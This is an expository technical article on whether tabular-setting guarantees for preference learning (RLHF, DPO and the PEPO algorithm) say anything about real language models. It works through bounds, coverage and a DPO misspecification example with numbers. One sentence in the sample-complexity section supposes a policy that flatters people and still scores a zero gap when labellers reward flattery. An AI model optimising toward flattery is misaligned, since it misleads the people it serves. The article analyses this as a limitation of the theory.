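# Do tabular-setting alignment guarantees say anything about real language models?

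## What does a tabular guarantee promise?

In learning from human preferences, a developer starts with a language model that already writes fluent text, has it produce two responses to the same request, and asks a person which is better. The developer then uses many such choices to train the model towards the kind of response people pick. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, credit the method with several of ChatGPT's skills, including answering follow-up questions and admitting mistakes.

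Much of the theory of alignment concerns how many labelled comparisons are enough to bring a model close to the best one possible. Any answer needs a mathematical description of the model, and the simplest is a table with a separate entry for every pair of prompt and response. Theorists call this the tabular setting. A real language model has a fixed number of weights and uses them for every prompt, so a theorem about tables does not automatically apply to it.

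### Prompts, rewards and comparisons

A prompt x is the text that a model receives, and y is a complete response to it. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response for each prompt. Every language model defines a policy, because it assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Prompts come from a distribution ν, which describes how often users send each one.

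The theory posits a reward r*(x,y) for every pair, a number between 0 and some maximum R_max that measures how much people like the response. Nobody observes this number. The learner sees only choices, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three units gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change how labellers choose. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

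A policy that pursued reward alone would end up putting all its probability on one response per prompt. It would also exploit every error in the estimated reward. Preference training therefore keeps the model close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model after supervised training on example answers. The quantity to maximise is

J_β(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts drawn from ν and responses drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β > 0 sets the weight of this penalty.

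Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises this objective in two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. In the first stage, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy, has labellers mark the better one in each pair, and fits a reward model r̂ by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The reward model is often the reference policy's network with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The second stage optimises J_β with r̂ in place of r*, typically using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This stage takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating new responses throughout training.

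### From the objective to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one supervised step, with no separate reward model and no generation during training. Its derivation solves the second stage of RLHF exactly, then substitutes the solution into the first stage.

Take a single prompt. The objective there is the sum over responses of π(y|x)·[r*(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the sum of π(y|x)·[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r*(x,y)/β]. Now define

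Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r*(x,y)/β) and π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The values of π* are positive and sum to one, so π* is a genuine policy. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π and π* are identical. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r*(x,y)/β).

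For example, if the reference policy gives three responses a probability of one third each, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives optimal probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 when β = 1. When β = 10, they are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, close to the reference policy. When β = 0.5, the best response gets 0.87.

**The last step, where π becomes equal to π*, works only if nothing restricts π.** Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in an appendix, where they optimise over "a general non-parametric policy class", which means any assignment of probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition by defining Π as the set of all mappings from prompts to distributions over responses. A table with one entry per prompt-response pair satisfies the condition,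 but a network with limited weights may not. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the condition fails, DPO can go wrong even on unlimited clean data.

The rest of the derivation is algebra. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives

r*(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

This looks useless at first, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for real text. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

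P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

In the three-response case with β = 1, the log-ratios of the best and worst responses differ by exactly 2, which is the difference in their rewards. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ where π* stands and chooses θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

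−log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The term β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) acts as an implicit reward. Each training step pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that for any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Here too, the policy can be any member of the set of all policies.

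DPO worked well in its first tests, on networks of up to six billion parameters. Its summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. These results do not depend on the derivation, but the claim that DPO and RLHF aim at the same policy does.

### Tabular, log-linear and neural policies

A policy class Π is the set of policies a model can represent by changing its parameters. The three classes that matter here differ in how they assign a score to each pair (x, y). All three turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes π(y|x) proportional to the exponential of the score.

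Suppose there are two prompts and three possible responses. Response A is short, B is long, and C is long and cites sources. A tabular policy has a separate score for each of the six prompt-response pairs, and each score can be set independently. A log-linear policy computes each pair's score as a weighted sum of its numerical features, which here are "long" and "cites sources", each 0 or 1. The neural policy in this example is a tiny network f that takes those two features and a number identifying the prompt, and passes them through two hidden units. It has six input weights, two biases and two output weights.

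| Policy class | Scores of A, B, C for prompt 1 | Scores of A, B, C for prompt 2 | Free parameters | Free parameters with 200 prompts and 300 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ | θ₄, θ₅, θ₆ | 6 | 60,000 |
| Log-linear | 0, w₁, w₁ + w₂ | 0, w₁, w₁ + w₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Neural | f(0,0,0), f(0,1,0), f(0,1,1) | f(1,0,0), f(1,1,0), f(1,1,1) | 10 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the same kinds of features still describe every pair. In the toy case the network has more parameters than the table, but only the table grows with each new prompt and response. Gopalan and colleagues note that real language models have far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs.

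Learning with shared parameters, which theorists call function approximation, carries information from seen cases to unseen ones. If a labeller prefers B to A on prompt 1, training raises w₁ in the log-linear policy, so the policy also favours B on prompt 2. In a table, that label leaves the entries for prompt 2 unchanged. The drawback of sharing appears when people want short answers to prompt 1 and long answers to prompt 2. A table can represent that pattern, but the log-linear policy cannot, because these features give both prompts the same scores.

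Realizability is the assumption that the true reward, or the optimal policy, lies inside the class that the algorithm searches. When this assumption fails, the class is misspecified. For a table, realizability holds automatically. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), a general analysis of reinforcement learning, treats tabular classes as "complete" because they contain every policy. It treats log-linear and neural classes as restricted, which means an algorithm can at best match the best policy in the class.

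The tabular and log-linear classes are more closely related than the example suggests, because a table is a log-linear policy with one feature per prompt-response pair. If each feature equals 1 for its own pair and 0 for all others, a weighted sum of features is a table entry. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) obtains both classes from one general softmax class. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the linear classes, with d_R features for the reward and d_P for the policy, and derives error bounds that depend on these dimensions instead of the number of responses. By the closed form, if π_ref is log-linear with weights θ_ref and the reward is linear in the same features with weights w, then π* is log-linear with weights θ_ref + w/β.

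Both assumptions entered the theory of preference learning for language models in 2023. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the reward is linear in fixed features that the learner knows. They explain that in a language model these features usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so that only a new last layer remains to be learned. In a footnote, they acknowledge that reward learning can also adjust the features in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they use as their example of a typical deployment, and say that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO with tabular classes. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the two assumptions to these two papers and list several later theoretical papers that assume realizability. They prove that when realizability holds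 for both reward and policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same value given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Both assumptions are still in use. Barla and colleagues prove their 2026 guarantee in the tabular setting, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) relies on "softmax linear" policies, another name for the log-linear class.

### How to read a sample-complexity statement

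Sample complexity is the number of labelled comparisons that is enough to reach a given accuracy. In a typical theorem, an algorithm given n comparisons returns a policy π̂ with J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided n exceeds some expression. Here J is the expected reward, with or without the KL penalty, and π* is the benchmark policy.

The tolerance ε applies to an average over prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, a policy with a gap of 0.01 can fail completely on one prompt in a hundred. The gap is measured using r*, the reward behind the labellers' choices, so if labellers reward flattery, a policy that flatters can have a gap of zero.

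The phrase "with high probability" means with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness in collecting the data, which includes the prompts that came up, the responses that were sampled and the choices the labellers made. With δ = 0.05, at most one dataset in twenty leads to a policy outside the tolerance. The value of δ does not measure the chance that a particular response is good.

Papers often state the error as a function of n, so the reader has to solve for n. If the error is at most √(A/n), then n ≥ A/ε² labels are enough to keep it at or below ε. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of labels by a hundred. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra labels, because δ usually enters through log(1/δ), which grows only from 3.0 to 7.6 when δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005.

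Order notation can hide large factors. O(·) drops constant factors, which might be 2 or 2,000. Õ(·) also drops logarithms, and authors sometimes use it to drop more. In Barla and colleagues' theorem, it hides logarithms of the numbers of prompts, responses and comparisons, as well as powers of R_max. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) summarises its main result as roughly C·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² examples, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and C measures the quality of the data. The full bound has another factor, which grows as e^(4·R_max) after the conversion to n.

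Huang and colleagues point out that such exponentials come from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is far better than the other, nearly every labeller picks it, and the labels carry almost no information about how much better it is. A response with a reward lead of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two leads apart takes a great many labels.

All of these are upper bounds, so the stated number of comparisons is enough, but fewer might be too. Only a lower bound can show that a method needs that many. Zhu and colleagues prove both kinds of bound for linear rewards. When the data is good enough, their method has an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of features. They also prove that no method can improve on its dependence on d and n in the worst case.

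### Coverage and pessimism

How good is "good enough"? Comparisons teach the learner about the responses that appear in them, so a policy that favours responses missing from the data is hard to evaluate. Let π_data be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The standard measure of how well it covers a target policy π* is

C* = Σ_x ν(x) Σ_y π*(y|x)² / π_data(y|x).

This is called single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each making up a quarter of the data, and the target always gives the same one. Only that response contributes to the sum, so C* = 1²/(1/4) = 4. A target that splits its probability evenly between two of the responses has C* = 2. The smallest possible value is 1, when the target matches the data distribution.

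All-policy coverage, C_all, is the largest value that the same formula takes for any policy in the class. If the class contains every policy, a policy that always gives the rarest response reaches this maximum. With uniform data over four responses, C_all is also 4. If one response makes up 97% of the data and the other three make up 1% each, C_all is 100, while C* is about 1.03 for a target that always gives the common response. If some response never appears in the data, C_all is infinite, even if no sensible policy would choose that response.

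Much of the theory assumes that π_data and π_ref are the same, as Huang and colleagues do. Barla and colleagues object that the two often differ in practice. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on it cannot find out the probability GPT-4 assigned to each response.

Whether a guarantee depends on C* or on C_all depends on how the algorithm treats uncertainty. Plain RLHF and DPO don't adjust the estimated reward for uncertainty. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.62 that could be off by 0.30, and another has an estimated reward of 0.60 that could be off by 0.02. An algorithm that makes no adjustment picks the first. A pessimistic algorithm lowers each estimate by its possible error, which is larger where the data is thin, so it compares 0.32 with 0.58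 and picks the second.

Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to whole policies. Their method collects all the reward functions that fit the data acceptably, scores each policy by the least favourable of them, and selects the policy with the highest score. They also construct a case with four responses where trusting the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any n above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

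The KL penalty already discourages straying from π_ref, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Up to constants, that divergence is the coverage coefficient of the policy being trained, so their method directly penalizes poor coverage. Their guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparator, whereas DPO's depends on all-policy coverage.

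Barla and colleagues get pessimism in a different way, and their result is a good specimen of a complete tabular guarantee. Their algorithm, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then scores every response by the lowest of the resulting probabilities, after a rescaling, so that a response does well only if all the policies favour it. For a table with |X| prompts and |Y| responses, they prove that

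Õ(C*·e^(R_max)·|X|·|Y|²·log(1/δ)/ε²)

comparisons suffice to come within ε of any target policy in the KL-penalised objective, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm does not need to know π_data. C_all does not appear, which is the achievement that Barla and colleagues emphasise. The exponential in R_max does appear, and they cite a conjecture that learning from a fixed dataset cannot avoid it. The factor |X|·|Y|² is the number of ways to choose a prompt and two responses to compare. In a table, a label on one such combination carries no information about another prompt, and the size of this factor for real text decides whether the guarantee has any content.

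## What does a tabular bound say when real numbers go in?

Solving PEPO's guarantee for the error gives a bound for a dataset of fixed size. Barla and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the gap to any target policy in the KL-penalised objective is at most of order

√(C*·e^(R_max)·|X|·|Y|²·log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a real language model, |X| and |Y| are enormous. To judge how much that matters, it helps to know where each factor enters the proof.

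### How PEPO works

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) trains L policies, each on a separate, equal share of the data. It uses the DPO loss with an extra number λ added inside the sigmoid. In the theory, λ is set for each prompt and pair of responses so that w wins in m comparisons count as a win rate of w/(m + 2). This correction is large only for pairs with few comparisons. Three wins out of four count as 50% instead of 75%, while 300 out of 400 count as 74.6%.

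PEPO then has to combine the L policies. Each has an implicit reward, β·log(π_ℓ/π_ref), but comparisons determine that reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so the L rewards may sit at different levels. To line them up, PEPO takes each policy's log-ratio and subtracts its average over the responses to the same prompt in the other L − 1 parts. Writing ζ_ℓ(x) for this average, the final policy is

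π_out(y|x) ∝ min_ℓ π_ℓ(y|x)·exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

### The three steps of the proof

The proof starts by showing that the estimates are pessimistic. For one prompt and one pair of responses, each of the L parts gives an estimate w/(m + 2) of the true win probability. The chance that all L estimates are too high is at most e^(−2L/7). Pessimism has to hold for every combination of a prompt and two responses, and there are |X|·|Y|² of these. Adding up the chances of failure gives at most |X|·|Y|²·e^(−2L/7), which is no larger than δ when

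L ≥ 3.5·ln(|X|·|Y|²/δ).

This step has a gap because the proof fits a separate win rate to every pair of responses, while a table has only one entry per response. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at the same odds, any policy that fits both results must have A beat C at nine to one. If A and C each beat the other half the time in the data, no policy fits all three win rates, and the equation the proof relies on fails.

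Next, the proof turns the gap J_β(π*) − J_β(π_out) into an estimation error. Part of this error is on responses drawn from π_out. Because the reward estimates are pessimistic, that part can only make π_out look worse than it is, so the proof can drop it. What remains is the average error on responses drawn from π*. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts this into an average over the data distribution, which introduces a factor C*. The gap is then at most √(C*·E), where E is the mean squared error of the estimated rewards under π_data. Without pessimism, the errors on π_out's responses would stay in the sum, and since π_out could be any policy, the bound would need C_all.

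The last step bounds E cell by cell, where a cell is one prompt with one pair of responses. A cell with probability p turns up about n·p times. Each policy sees only one part in L of those comparisons, so the squared error of its win rate is about L/(n·p). The cell's weight in the average is p, so the two p's cancel, and every cell contributes about L/n, however rare it is. The sum over all cells is L·|X|·|Y|²/n. Allowing for the randomness of the counts brings in another L, and converting win rates into rewards brings in e^(R_max). The resulting lemma is

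E ≤ Õ(e^(R_max)·|X|·|Y|²·L²·log(1/δ)/n).

### Counting the responses

Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1, one of the models that Barla and colleagues train, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹¹, possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

The dataset is smaller. Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses in *UltraFeedback* (2023), with four models answering each prompt. GPT-4 scored the responses, which gave 340,025 comparisons. Barla and colleagues train on a reduced version (described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026) that pairs the highest-scored response to each prompt with one of the other three, picked at random. This version has about 61,100 training comparisons.

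Suppose there are 10⁵ possible prompts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, coverage is the best possible (C* = 1), and δ = 0.05. If every constant and logarithm hidden by the order notation equals 1, the bound on the gap with 61,100 comparisons is about 10⁵¹¹. Even the worst policy can lose at most 1 in expected reward, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out no policy.

The table below uses the same values to find how many comparisons would bring the gap down to 0.1. It leaves out the factor L², which would raise every figure in the last column.

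| Prompts | Possible responses | Policies in the ensemble, L | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 26 | 52,000 |
| 1 | 128,000 (a single token) | 93 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁵ | 83 million (100 tokens, 1.2 options per step) | 179 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 10⁵ | 10⁵¹¹ (100 tokens, any string) | 8,283 | 10¹⁰²⁹ |
| 10⁵ | 10¹⁵⁵⁸ (305 tokens, any string) | 25,158 | 10³¹²³ |

A dataset of this size is enough for one prompt with eight possible answers. The last row uses 305 tokens, the average response length in UltraFeedback.

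Even if we exclude the gibberish that no model would write, which is nearly all of the 10⁵¹¹ strings, the number of comparisons needed is far beyond any dataset. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The third row of the table assumes a branching factor of only 1.2, which over a hundred steps still produces 83 million responses to each prompt.

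The theorem has a second form for heavy regularisation, in which the error shrinks as 1/(β·n) instead of 1/√n. This form still has the factor |X|·|Y|², so it doesn't help here.

### The size of the ensemble

The formula for the number of policies in the ensemble, L = ⌈3.5·ln(|X|·|Y|²/δ)⌉, depends on the logarithm of |Y|, which is proportional to the length of the response. Each extra token therefore adds about 82 policies. For 100-token responses, 10⁵ prompts and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,283 policies, and each would train on about seven of the 61,100 comparisons.

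The error lemma contains L², which is about 69 million here. The final theorem omits it because L is a logarithm and Õ(·) drops logarithms. Barla and colleagues point out that the error grows with L and recommend the smallest value that still ensures pessimism. Their language-model experiments use two to four policies, which puts e^(−2L/7) between 32% and 56% for a single cell, so the proof does not guarantee that the estimates are pessimistic.

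### Counting only the responses in the dataset

The most generous reading of the theorem applies it only to the prompts and responses in the data. A table shares nothing between prompts, so each prompt can have its own short list of responses. In the reduced UltraFeedback, |X| is then 61,100 and |Y| is 2, and the ensemble needs only 54 policies.

The bound on the gap is now 5.7, which is still more than the largest possible loss. Restoring the hidden L² raises the bound to about 308. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because each new comparison comes with a new prompt, so |X| grows as fast as n. Using all four responses and all 340,025 comparisons in the full dataset only lowers the bound from 5.7 to 5.0.

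This reading also undermines the proof, since almost every comparison now occurs exactly once. Barla and colleagues assume that repeated comparisons are split evenly, so that a comparison occurring N times appears between N/L − 1 and N/L times in each part. For N = 1 and L = 54, the upper limit is 0.02, so no part could contain the comparison, yet one of them must. Rounding the upper limit up to 1 fixes the contradiction, and the error bound still holds because it uses only the lower limit. But the bound on the error in the cell's win rate becomes roughly √(L/(N + L)) = √(54/55), or 0.99, when the largest possible error is 1.

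The correction λ breaks down as well. Its formula is

λ = σ⁻¹(w/m) − σ⁻¹(w/(m + 2)),

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid. If a response wins its only comparison, w/m = 1 and λ is infinite. If it loses, the formula subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity and has no value. In practice, Barla and colleagues set λ to 0.1 everywhere.

The per-prompt averages ζ_ℓ(x) are no more useful. Suppose a prompt appears once, in part 7. The policy trained on part 7 has data on that prompt, but the other parts contain no responses to it, so the policy's average is over an empty set. The other 53 policies have a response to average over but were trained without data on the prompt, and the proof allows their fitted win rates there to be arbitrary. The minimum over the ensemble is then taken over one estimate whose level is undefined and 53 that contain no information.

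### The dependence on e^(R_max)

The exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response nearly always wins, a tiny error in the win rate becomes a large error in the reward. The proof multiplies the error by e^(R_max) to allow for this and then squares the product, which should give a factor of e^(2·R_max), but the lemma and the theorem have only e^(R_max). At R_max = 5, these factors are about 22,026 and 148.

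*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that such bounds become vacuous once R_max is moderately large, which is common in practice because one response is often unquestionably better than the other. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, removes the exponential by choosing which responses to compare during training. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for general policy classes also contains an exponential in R_max, so the problem isn't specific to the tabular setting.

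### A loose bound or a hard problem?

An upper bound can be vacuous only because its proof is loose, and this proof is loose. It adds L/n for every cell, including cells with almost no chance of occurring. A cell with probability p can't add more than about p to the average error in win rates, so a more careful proof would cap its contribution at about p. The total would then be at most about 1, instead of more than 10¹⁰²⁵. But it would still be close to 1 unless the data covered much of the probability, and a dataset in which hardly any comparison repeats covers very little of it, so the tighter bound would be vacuous too.

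One of the two factors of |Y| is also avoidable. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di et al., 2026) studies a tabular learner that sees a noisy score for each response, which is more informative than a choice between two. When the KL penalty is weak, the paper's pessimistic algorithm has an error of order √(|X|·|Y|·C*/n), where C* is now the largest ratio between π* and the data distribution. For 100-token responses, this lowers the number of examples needed from about 10¹⁰²⁹ to about 10⁵¹⁸.

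Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In their worst-case example, the data covers all responses to a prompt equally. A third of the responses have a reward slightly above one half, and the rest have a reward slightly below it. Each response gets only n/|Y| samples, so a difference of about √(|Y|/n) is too small to detect. Coverage is good, with C* equal to 3, because the KL penalty spreads π* over all the good responses. The algorithm still can't identify the good responses, because a score for one gives no information about any other.

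This lower bound matters at realistic sizes too. Ji and colleagues show that with fewer than roughly 10·|X|·|Y|·C*·log|Y| examples, the worst-case error is at least of order 1/log|Y|. With 10⁵ prompts, three responses per prompt and C* = 5, that threshold is about 16 million examples. Allowing more responses cannot make the worst case easier, since the reference policy might assign the extra responses zero probability.

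Does the number of responses always have to matter? Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied the same kind of table without a KL penalty. They found matching upper and lower bounds of order

√(|X|·(C* − 1)/n) + |X|/n,

up to logarithms. The number of responses has gone, although it can return through C*, which equals |Y| when the data is spread evenly over the responses and the target always gives the same one. The number of prompts remains. If the dataset contains nothing but perfect responses, C* is 1 and the square root vanishes, but |X|/n does not. For 10⁵ prompts and 61,100 examples it is 1.6, so in the worst case any tabular learner loses a constant share of the reward.

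### Why a table cannot generalise

Rashidinejad and colleagues attribute the |X|/n term to "missing mass," which comes from prompts whose best response never appears in the data. If 10⁵ prompts are equally likely and a developer draws 61,100 at random, the next user's prompt is missing from the data 54% of the time. With a million equally likely prompts, that rises to 94%.

A table learns nothing about a prompt that is missing from the dataset. The DPO loss is a sum over the comparisons in the dataset, and the entries for an unseen prompt appear in none of its terms. Gradient descent therefore never changes those entries, and a policy that starts at π_ref stays there for that prompt. Suppose labellers have compared hundreds of answers to "What is the capital of France?" A table has separate entries for "Tell me the capital of France", so those comparisons don't affect them. Pessimism can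 keep the policy from relying on an arbitrary estimate, but it can't improve the estimate.

Learning about unseen cases requires an assumption that connects them to seen ones. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in reinforcement learning, describes the usual way to state this assumption, which is to restrict the learner to a class of candidate functions that encodes a prior belief about what a good one looks like. In the tabular setting, the learner has to compete with every possible policy, so the number of samples it needs grows with the number of prompts.

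Barla and colleagues' trained models beat the starting models on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark with its own set of 805 prompts. Training a table would not have changed its answers to new prompts, so the improvement has to come from the parameters that a real network shares between prompts. This is evidence against their suggestion that their good experimental results may mean the tabular setting is accurate enough for practical post-training.

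## Does DPO still do what its derivation says when the model is not a table?

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A neural network can't, because the shared parameters that let it generalise also constrain the probabilities it can assign. Gopalan and colleagues worked out that DPO still picks the policy that best fits the labellers' choices among those the network can represent, but that this policy can rank the responses wrongly. The ranking depends on which pairs the labellers compared most often.

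### DPO as a weighted projection

Let R_Π be the set of implicit rewards, β·log(π/π_ref), that the policies in Π can produce. A model with d parameters can vary its implicit reward in at most d independent directions, while the true reward r* has a separate value for every prompt-response pair. Suppose the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and let n(x,y,y′) be the number of times they compare y with y′ on prompt x. With enough labels for the observed win rates to equal the true ones, the implicit reward of the DPO policy is

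r_DPO = argmin over r in R_Π of Σ n(x,y,y′)·KL(p*‖p_r),

where p* = σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)) and p_r = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)).

Here p* is the true probability that y beats y′, and p_r is the probability that the policy implies. The divergence between them is p*·log(p*/p_r) + (1 − p*)·log((1 − p*)/(1 − p_r)), which is zero when they agree. If y wins 73% of the time, a policy that implies 60% has a divergence of 0.04, and one that implies 27% has a divergence of 0.46. The sum multiplies each pair's divergence by the number of times that pair was compared, so pairs that nobody compared add nothing to it. The only step in the proof is to write the DPO loss as this sum plus the randomness in the labels, which no policy can change.

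When the model is a table, R_Π contains r* up to a constant for each prompt. Every divergence can then be zero at once, regardless of how many comparisons each pair has. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO in this case as projecting r* onto itself. In a smaller policy class, there may be no policy that matches every win rate. The DPO fit must then have errors, and they fall on the pairs with few comparisons. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, its slope depends on where most of the data points lie.

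Even if the class contains a policy close to the best one, the method may not select it. It selects the policy that fits the preferences best, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a policy far from the best one may fit just as well or better unless a further condition links good fit to closeness.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' example has a single prompt and three responses with rewards r* = [2, 3, 1], so people like response 2 best and response 3 least. The policy has one parameter, θ:

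π_θ ∝ [e^θ, e^(−θ), 1].

Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third, so with rewards of [1, 2, 0] the starting policy has an expected reward of 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the labellers' choices unchanged.

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so a good method should lower θ. But DPO has to set θ from the differences between pairs.

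| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference in implicit reward | Value of βθ that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

No value of βθ matches all three rows. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO matches the second row and sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 0.5 when β = 2. The probabilities move from one third each to 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the expected reward falls from 1.00 to 0.88. The reward falls even though the labels are correct and people do prefer response 1 to response 3. This is because the only parameter that can raise the probability of response 1 also lowers that of response 2, which is the best of the three.

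Other counts reverse the outcome. The next table uses β = 1. Its second and fourth rows match runs by Gopalan and colleagues, and the other results follow from the projection formula.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
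| Nearly all 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Nearly all 1–2 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |

The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever the number of 1–3 comparisons exceeds twice the number of 1–2 comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of 2–3 comparisons. If there are equally many 1–2 and 2–3 comparisons, this happens when 1–3 comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data.

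The usual explanations for a bad result don't apply. The formula assumes unlimited labels and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum, so there is no sampling or optimisation error. Coverage is also good. The reference policy gives every response a third of the probability, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Even in the dataset with counts of 5, 5 and 50, response 2 makes up a twelfth of the responses, which gives C_all = 12. Unlimited data would normally make up for such a modest value.

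Two-stage RLHF would not have this problem if its reward model learned r* exactly. The starting policy has no KL penalty and scores 1 on the RLHF objective, so the best policy in the class scores at least 1. Its expected reward before subtracting the penalty is therefore also at least 1. With β = 1, the best value of θ is about −1, which gives an expected reward of 1.42.

### How far the example reaches

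Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis is local. It holds when β is large enough to keep the policy close to π_ref. They replace the curved surface R_Π with its tangent at the reference policy, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/β. They prove that a large enough β exists but don't say how large it is for a real network. Practitioners tend to use small values of β. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained with β = 0.01, which they call a standard choice for DPO.

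The three-response failure does not depend on this approximation, because the differences in implicit reward in that example are exactly linear in θ. A larger β reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. With counts of 5, 5 and 50 and β = 10, the expected reward still falls, but to 0.987 rather than 0.90.

The local analysis also gives a formula for the policy that RLHF would choose:

θ_RLHF ≈ θ_ref + (1/β)·F⁻¹·g.

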